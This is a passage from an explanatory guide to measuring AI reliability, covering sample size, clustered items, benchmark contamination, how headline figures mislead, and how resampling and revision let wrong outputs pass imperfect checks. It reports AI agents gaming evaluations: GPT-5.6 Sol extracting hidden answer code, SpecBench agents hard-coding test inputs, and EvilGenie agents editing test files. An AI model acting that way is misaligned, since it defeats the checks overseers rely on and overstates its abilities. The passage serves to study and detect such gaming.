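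Other evidence can help, such as a simple design, a good record with similar products, or a proof that the program has some property. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence justified more confidence than testing alone, but that this confidence often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

Faster computers have since made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and found their basic message still valid, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. When many tests can be run, they argued, the limit becomes how far we can trust the test equipment and the procedure that judges each result. AI developers face the same limit when they use one model to generate a million test cases and another to grade them. A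 million trials are more than enough for a claim of 0.001%, but the claim's reliability depends on the grader's accuracy.

### Related items count for less

The calculations so far assume the items are independent, but test sets often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several citations from one report. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so the fifth question provides less new information than the first.

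For groups of equal size, the *effective sample size* is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that every item in a group has the same result. The denominator arises because each item shares some of its variation with *m* − 1 others.

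If 500 questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry as much information as about 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 167 independent questions. With a score of 90%, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 500 independent questions.

Larger groups reduce the effective sample size much more. If the 500 questions came in ten groups of 50, with the same correlation, they would give about as much information as 20 independent questions. Adding more questions to those ten groups would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by *ρ*, which is 20 here. Taking a few citations from each of many reports is therefore usually better than taking many from a few.

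Most of the faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's test of reference checkers came from one document. RefChecker caught 32 out of 33, which gives a Wilson interval of 85% to 99%, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because so many of the references share a source.

The clustered standard error, a common correction, estimates the shared variation from the data. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow when the test set was small. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate at every size. If nobody on the team can fit such a model, a cautious alternative is to treat each group as one item, for example by recording whether a report contains any citation that the checker missed. This measures something slightly different, but reports are more likely to be independent of each other than citations within the same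 report.

### These questions, or questions like them

Running the same questions again is a special case of grouping. Suppose a model answers 50 questions ten times each and gets the same 45 right every time. We can be almost certain of its score on these 50 questions, but we are still very uncertain how it would do on 50 others. The 500 answers are no more useful than 50 for estimating that.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names these two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the benchmark accuracy is almost exactly 90%, while the interval for the generalized accuracy is still 79% to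 96%.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This means one model can be clearly better on a benchmark's questions without good evidence that it is better on similar questions in general.

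Benchmark accuracy is all an office needs if the test set contains every form the office processes. Someone choosing a model for future work usually needs generalized accuracy, and should use the wider interval.

Keller and colleagues use *generalized linear mixed models* to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely. These models analyse all the answers together and estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. They produced narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they require further assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. The evaluator can check some of those assumptions against the data.

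The same analysis can help decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful for "Formal Fallacies", while new questions would be more useful for "Penguins in a Table".

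### Draw items from real use

An interval for generalized accuracy describes only the population the test items came from. Even a narrow interval is no help if these "similar questions" differ from the work people will submit, so the evaluator has to make sure they match.

The most reliable way to build a test set is to choose items at random from a complete record of real work. For the citation checker, that record could be every citation in the reports the editor received during the past six months. The editor might randomly pick 100 reports and then three citations from each. An expert would read the source for each of the 300 citations to establish which citations are sound.

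The test set should include items that are hard to test. If the evaluator drops citations from badly scanned PDFs because the software cannot read them, the score will measure the checker's performance only on clean files. It is better to decide in advance how each outcome counts, including a crash or a refusal. Items that a developer remembers from past debugging are useful for finding faults, but they belong in a separate set.

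The result may still not carry over to other users. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, so an operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another. A hospital that adopts a checker tested on mathematics papers needs to test it again on medical reports. The original users should also retest it on a new sample from time to time, because the people and AI systems that produce the work will change.

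### Keep rare and costly classes in view

A purely random sample may contain too few of the items that matter most. If a class makes up 1% of real work, a random sample of 50 will contain no examples of it about 60% of the time.

Suppose a medical publisher handles 50,000 citations a year, and 1,000 of them (2%) support statements about drug doses. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of these. Even if all six were sound, the upper limit on the error rate for dose citations would be 39%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The limit depends on the number of items in the subgroup, however large the whole test is.

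The publisher could instead choose 150 citations at random from the dose statements and 150 from the rest. Imagine that the expert finds these errors:

| Type of statement | Share of real work | Faulty in sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 2% | 15 of 150 | 10% |
| Everything else | 98% | 3 of 150 | 2% |

The publisher now knows that citations for drug doses are much less reliable than the others, with an error rate of 10% compared with 2%. Weighting each rate by its share of real work gives an overall rate of 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 2.2%. The raw rate in the sample, 18 out of 300 or 6%, is higher because the sample deliberately contains too many dose statements. The results should include both the overall rate and the rate for doses, since the average hides the figure that a doctor most needs.

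Using the error list to choose classes by their consequences or by how the check works is more dependable than guessing at difficulty. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models.

Even a fairly large test set can contain very few of the items that an estimate depends on. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are at least 16 hours long.

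The estimate comes from a curve relating success to task length, so the shorter tasks contribute. But if a model completes nearly all of them, they reveal little about the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. In a hypothetical case where it completed three of the five longest tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would run from 23% to 88%. Another hundred short tasks would barely narrow the range. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable until it has more long tasks.

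### Exclude items seen in training

A model that was trained on a test item may have memorized the answer. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new work, and a larger test set only narrows the confidence interval around that inflated score. The earlier case of GPT-5.2 and the parameter `edit_only` suggests how this can happen with public benchmarks.

The strongest protection is to keep the items secret. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, for example, developers can volunteer models for testing on blind data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes, and reviews of public benchmarks have found many of them. An organisation can reduce this problem by letting a few independent reviewers see the items, or by publishing old items when it replaces them.

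The test set can also use work created after the model's training data ends. Recent citations, bug reports and exam papers are often easy to find, though a new item may still be a close copy of an old one. The items need to be replaced regularly because the next model may be trained on them.

You can look for signs of memorisation by comparing scores on old and new items of the same kind. This comparison also needs a reasonable number of items. If a model gets 45 of 50 old items right and 39 of 50 new ones, the difference is 12 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 14. A drop larger than the margin of error might still have another cause, such as harder questions in the new set, so it helps to test an older model that has seen neither set. If the two sets are equally difficult, that model should score about the same on both.

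Developers can cause the same problem by hand. If they adjust a detector's threshold until it scores well on a test set, or repair a checker after studying each of its mistakes there, the final score on that set will be too high. They should make such adjustments on one set of items and keep another for a single measurement at the end. For the citation checker, all the citations from a report should go into the same set. Otherwise the developers might adjust the checker to a journal's unusual reference style using half of a report's citations, then measure it on the other half.

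## Read the headline figure

Even a well-designed test produces more results than fit in an advertisement or a league table, so whoever publishes them usually picks one number. This *headline figure* might be a detector's accuracy or a model's score on a benchmark. To understand it, you need the answers to six questions:

1. What counts as a success?
2. Which items did the test include?
3. Who judged the results?
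4. How many attempts did the system get at each item?
5. Under what settings did it run?
6. Which groups does the average combine?

A different answer to any of them can change the figure, sometimes enormously, even if everyone has counted correctly.

### What counts as a success

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which a check gives the right result, including sound items that pass. When faults are rare, these passes can make up nearly all the right results. If 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, a check that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 sound items and wrong about the 100 faulty ones, so it is 99% accurate. The table compares it with a check that flags 90 of the faulty items and 198 of the sound ones.

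| | Flags nothing | Flags 90 faulty and 198 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 94% |

When faults are rare, a check that passes everything can be more accurate than one that detects faults. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items that pass, corrects for this by giving faulty and sound items equal weight, however rare the faults are. Asking for the two rates separately is still better, because calculating how far to trust a flag requires both.

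With AI agents, people can disagree about whether an individual result is a success. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated, by METR's definition of cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software.

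The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change the headline figure a lot. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves 8 legitimately, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (8 out of 14) if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would therefore be below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. If the suite has few longer tasks, there is little evidence of how far above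 20 hours the time horizon is.

The 11.3-hour estimate describes what Sol achieved within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The figure of over 270 hours counts passing results obtained by any means, including stolen answers, which are no evidence that the model could do the work. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

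METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects the test's instructions.

### Which items the test included

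Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised that the detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether text came from a person or an AI system such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It also said the detector's training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, challenged both claims in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025). According to the FTC, Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using only research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had published test results for academic and non-academic text, and Workado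 had advertised the academic result.

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje's description of their student project, reports nearly the same accuracy for research abstracts. The table shows their figures beside those in the complaint.

| Text | Accuracy | Share of AI-written text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% |

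The 98% was therefore a real measurement, but of different material. A marketing writer who wanted to know whether a detector would flag an AI-written blog post needed the figure in the second row.

The FTC also simplified the results when it announced a proposed settlement in April 2025. It described 53%, the share of AI-written texts the detector caught, as the "accuracy rate" on general text, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would flag half of all human writing as well as half of all AI writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector passed about 96% of the human texts. Its flags would then still be evidence of AI writing, even though it missed nearly half of the AI texts.

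Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep the test data, any statistical analysis, and records of why the data suit the product's expected uses and how it kept training and test data separate. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

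Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement on its website about the supporting evidence. The final order's provisions don't include that requirement, so Workado must have evidence for its next accuracy claim but doesn't have to show it to customers.

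### Who judged the results

The choice of judge can change a figure as much as the choice of items. METR found that maintainers rejected many of the AI-written patches that had passed an automated grader. A company that grades its own product also decides which errors count.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

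The advertised rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the company counts as "severe" and whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, statements or something else. A summary could contain many errors that the company classed as minor. If the rate is one severe error per 100,000 statements and a summary contains 50 statements, about one summary in 2,000 contains a severe error. Whoever judged the summaries also had to notice the errors, which may require comparing each summary with the patient's full record. Supporting such a low rate takes about 300,000 trials even if none of them fails, as the earlier table of clean trials showed.

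The attorney general's investigation found that Pieces had developed the metrics itself, and that they were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement doesn't describe the tests behind Pieces's figure or any measurement of the true rate. Outsiders therefore have a harder time assessing the case against the figure than the case against Workado, where the FTC could cite published results.

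Pieces agreed to disclose accurately how reliable its products are and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. The law firm Kelley Drye writes in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that the company must either clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general's office can end it after one year at Pieces' request.

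An outside evaluator is usually a better judge than the seller, but it may depend on the seller for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It still advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

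### How many attempts the system got

A system that gets several attempts at each task can score well even if any one attempt is likely to fail. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was launched, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software. The model succeeded in at least one of its four attempts on 99.2% of the tasks.

The success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. It would be 99.2% if Astra solved that share of the tasks on every attempt and never solved the rest. It would be about 70% if each attempt at each task had a 70% chance of success, since the chance of all four attempts failing would then be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. In that case Astra would succeed on all four attempts for only 24% of the tasks.

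Two systems with the same success rate per attempt can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose two agents each attempt every task five times. Agent A always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the other 30%, while agent B has a 70% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
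| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 70% | 16.8% |

A developer who can reliably recognise a correct answer may prefer agent B, because running it several times will almost always produce one. A shop that wants an agent to issue refunds needs the right amount every time, so it would be better off with agent A. The shop could find out which kinds of refund agent A gets wrong and give those to a person, whereas agent B might get any refund wrong.

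Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, distinguishes predictable failures from unpredictable ones. The researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They report that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

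The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and later models may be more consistent. Their measure of overall reliability combines consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well it predicts its own failures. Repeating an identical task tests only consistency. The Princeton group found that agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but could fail when someone worded the same request differently, so a test for everyday use should also vary the wording.

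### Under which settings it ran

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, and ARC Prize regards both as valid. They come from different *harnesses*, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves.

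ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. A model keeps only the notes it writes between one move and the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra could do:

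| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Each headline score is the best of six effort levels. This choice makes little difference for the Provider Adapter, whose lowest score was 96.7%, but a large difference for the Standard harness, whose lowest was 17.5%.

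OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness made its models look worse than they are in use. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the same two memory features. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its products use these features, so a test without them may be a poor guide to the performance customers will see.

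ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Readers can therefore use the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models under a shared interface, and the 99.9% to see how well it plays with its developer's own memory features.

Comparing figures from different tests can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW admits it had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead on that harness, but by 55 points rather than the published 92.

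Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both figures can be true because a player who finishes a game still loses points for using too many moves. Astra's 62.7% is a score for efficiency, so it isn't directly comparable to the 100%, which is the share of games people can finish.

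### Which groups the average combines

An average can look good even if a system fails completely on one kind of item. Suppose a hospital tests a prescription checker on 1,000 prescriptions with known errors. In 950 the dose is wrong, and in the other 50 two of the drugs are dangerous together. The checker catches 931 of the wrong doses, or 98%, and none of the dangerous combinations. Its overall detection rate is 93.1%.

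That figure is correct for the hospital's mix of errors, but not for a ward of older patients who take many drugs. If half the errors there were dangerous combinations, the checker would catch only 49% of all errors on the ward. A second checker that caught 85% of each kind would have a lower headline figure but be much more useful there.

An average also treats a trivial failure and a disastrous one as equal unless someone weights them differently. The Princeton group contrasts an agent that returns results in the wrong format with one that deletes a company's live database. An accuracy score would count both as failures. The group therefore recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average.

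### When a flawed figure still ranks correctly

Few people choosing between products have time to investigate every figure in this much detail. A shared benchmark lets them compare many systems with little effort, and it can rank those systems correctly even if every score is wrong. The announcement of the US draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

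To see when this happens, suppose a grader detects a share *d* of wrong answers and falsely rejects a share *f* of correct ones. A model that really solves a share *q* of the problems will on average score

(1 − *f*)*q* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *d*) + (*d* − *f*)*q*.

If *d* is greater than *f*, and both are the same for every model, a better model has a higher expected score. With *d* at 80% and *f* at 5%, models that really solve 60% and 50% of the problems have expected scores of 65% and 57.5%. Both scores are too high, but the order is right. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, so detecting it takes a larger test.

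The order can change if the grader makes more mistakes about one model than another. Suppose the weaker model's wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader detects only 60% of them. That model then scores 67.5% and overtakes the better one. Cheating can also change the order. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If its cheating counted as success, Sol would appear far ahead of both.

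Rankings are most trustworthy when all the systems face the same items under the same settings and the gaps between their scores are large. The stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified changed the order of closely matched agents but hardly changed the leaderboard where scores were more spread out. A ranking is also more convincing if it stays the same after a reasonable change in method. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, but each was the best result so far with the harness used.

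The best product in a correct ranking may still not be good enough. A hospital choosing between two systems that write clinical notes can use a flawed error rate to pick the better one if the flaws affect both about equally. But to decide whether doctors must check every note, the hospital needs to know how often the notes are actually wrong.

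## When outputs are selected to pass, and when checks miss the same errors

A check's *miss rate* is the share of faulty items that it passes, and people usually measure it by running the check once on each item. But many AI systems write new programs until one passes the tests, or revise a program until it passes. Each error the tests catch leads to another attempt, while an error they miss ends the search and reaches the user. Misses can therefore be far more common than the measured rate suggests.

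### Trying until something passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) analysed what happens when a model keeps trying until an imperfect check passes one of its answers. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, then of every 100 attempts, 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones pass on average, so a passing answer is right 71% of the time. If only 5% are correct, 5 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones pass, and a passing answer is right 34% of the time.

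In general, if *q* is the share of attempts that are correct and *m* is the miss rate, a passing answer is right with probability

*q* / (*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more reliable. If another model gets the same problem right 75% of the time on its first try, the model with a 20% success rate can never match it by resampling, because its passing answers are right only 71% of the time.

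To find how often the model ends up with a right answer, multiply this probability by the chance that at least one attempt passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this and extends it to mixtures of several models. With a miss rate of 10%, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | 20% of attempts correct | 5% of attempts correct | No attempt ever correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% right, 8% wrong | 5% right, 9.5% wrong | 10% wrong |
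| 5 | 58% right, 23% wrong | 19% right, 36% wrong | 41% wrong |
| 20 | 71% right, 29% wrong | 33% right, 63% wrong | 88% wrong |

In the remaining cases nothing passes, which is the best result for a problem the model cannot solve. With 20 attempts, this happens only 12% of the time.

Real workloads mix easy and hard problems, and with such a mix, extra attempts make passing answers less reliable. Suppose a model faces 100 problems, 50 that it gets right on 80% of attempts and 50 that it can never solve, and the check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt each, about 46 answers pass and 6 of them are wrong, or 13%. With up to 20 attempts each, stopping at the first pass, about 94 answers pass and 45 are wrong, or 48%. The check is as good as before, but the model now gets a wrong answer past it on most of the problems it can't solve.

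The number of attempts before a pass is therefore worth recording. In this example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is right 87% of the time. This falls to 61% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 24% if it comes on the third, because a model that has failed twice is probably working on one of the impossible problems.

### Experiments with resampling

Stroebl and colleagues tested their analysis on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They had models write many solutions to each exercise, checked the solutions with the original tests, and used a much larger set of tests as the reference standard. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests.

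They also assigned a value of 1 to each correct solution and a penalty to each wrong solution that passed. When the penalty was 4, none of the four models compared benefited from more than five attempts per exercise, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The results varied between models, and for some the share of wrong solutions rose only slowly with further attempts.

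These models and exercises are old, but Iyengar's study from October 2026 found a related pattern that matters when replacing a model with a better one. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two studies use different denominators. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then in 100 attempts each, the weak model would produce 10 correct passes and 1.4 wrong ones, and the strong model 90 correct passes and 3.1 wrong ones. The strong model's passes would be more reliable (3% wrong instead of 12%), even though the tests catch a smaller share of its errors.

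Iyengar therefore recommends measuring a check again whenever the model changes. Using the old miss rate of 1.5% would make the new model's passes look about twenty times safer than they are.

The number of attempts also affects how strict a check should be. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired software, with a language model judging whether each patch was good enough. With one attempt, the judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Using no judge worked best for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

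### Revising until the tests pass

After a failure, a system can read the failed test and revise its work instead of starting again. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this produces a real repair, using 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each issue, the model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue description. If the patch failed the test, the model saw the test and the error messages and could change either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The project's own tests stayed hidden from the model and served as the reference standard.

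| | Passed the model's test | Of these, failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude, after revision | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o, first version | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 22 | 13 (59%) |

A pass after revision was much less reliable than a pass at the first attempt. The samples are small, but even the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for Claude's 64% (43% to 80%) is well above 22%. Some of the increase would occur without any fitting to the test, because the revised patches are for issues where the first patch failed, and these are probably harder. The experiment does not separate the effect of harder issues from the effect of fitting to the test.

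One example of fitting involves a bug in Django's administration pages, which displayed a stored JSON value as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. The model's test covered only that value. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and displayed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. The patch passed this test, but the project's tests also include a value that JSON cannot represent, which Django should display as ordinary text.

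Eight of Claude's 22 revised patches passed the project's tests, but one of those eight issues already had a correct patch, which the model's test had wrongly rejected. Revision also turned two other correct patches into wrong ones. The net gain was therefore five issues out of 449, although a developer who saw only the model's test would have counted 22.

Better tests help a great deal. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models revise their patches using the project's tests for the issue, only 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed those tests and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still failed, because they broke something else in the program.

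The same problem affects newer agents on larger projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests try one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the instructions require to work together. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

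Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever of three search strategies it used to find improvements. The gap reached 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some projects over 25,000 lines, though size predicted it only roughly. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

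*SpecBench* calls the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent has pursued the score at the expense of the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn such behaviour, takes a narrower view and does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as enough evidence of reward hacking. An agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap as one that ignored the problem. The program is unfit for use in both cases, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know which one occurred.

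### Hold one check back

The usual remedy is a *held-back check*, which is hidden from the system and which nobody uses to choose or improve an output. A developer might give an agent two thirds of the tests and run the rest once, on the finished program. The held-back tests should be a different kind of test from the visible ones, as in SpecBench, or they may miss the same errors.

Even when a test's contents are hidden, a system that receives the results can produce wrong outputs that pass. Ahmed and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the models could not see the test and received only a pass or fail result for their patch. Of the patches that passed after revision, 8 of Claude's 14 and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 failed the project's tests. The models also resolved fewer issues than when they could see the test.

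A pass/fail result alone can make a check less reliable, because the system can use it to decide when to try again. Suppose wrong programs pass a held-back check 10% of the time. Used once on a finished program, the check catches 90% of wrong programs. If every failure sends the program back for another attempt, and each new version is also wrong with the same 10% chance of passing, a wrong program passes within 20 attempts 88% of the time. The calculation is the same as for resampling because the check is no longer held back.

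Using a held-back check to choose between versions makes it less reliable in the same way. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of a citation checker on the same 100 held-back citations. If each version is really right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 78%, purely by luck. On new citations, that version would be right about 70% of the time.

The developer should therefore log every use of the held-back set, including runs that led to no change. Once someone has used a held-back test to repair a program, that test counts as visible. A team that expects several rounds of repair can therefore prepare several small held-back sets at the start and use one per round.

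Other methods can be better than held-back tests at catching an agent that games its tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming problems where agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model judge was very effective in unambiguous cases, and held-back tests brought only a minimal improvement. A table of copied answers is easy to recognise in the code, but code that fails to combine features, as in SpecBench, may look fine until someone runs it.

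Training a model on a check's results also selects for outputs that pass, but on a larger scale. Developers may use only the answers that pass as training examples, or reward the model directly for passing. The second method is now common. Jiang and colleagues found that 24 of 39 representative models for resolving software issues, released between February 2025 and May 2026, used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

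Stroebl and colleagues warn that an imperfect check lets wrong answers into the training data. In the earlier example, where 5% of attempts are correct and the check misses 10% of errors, about two thirds of the answers that pass are wrong. A model trained on them may make those errors more often, so the developer can't rely on a miss rate measured before training. The developer needs to measure it again on the trained model's outputs, using a reference standard that was not used in training.

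### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second check can catch errors that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both (20% × 20%). A third such check would reduce this to 0.8%.

Now suppose that 15% of all errors belong to a class that none of the checks can detect. Each check still misses 20% of all errors, these 15% plus another 5% that vary from check to check.

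| Number of checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |

The second check removes most of the errors it can, and the third removes almost no more. Multiplying the miss rates of the three checks would give 8 missed errors in 1,000, but the true number is 150.

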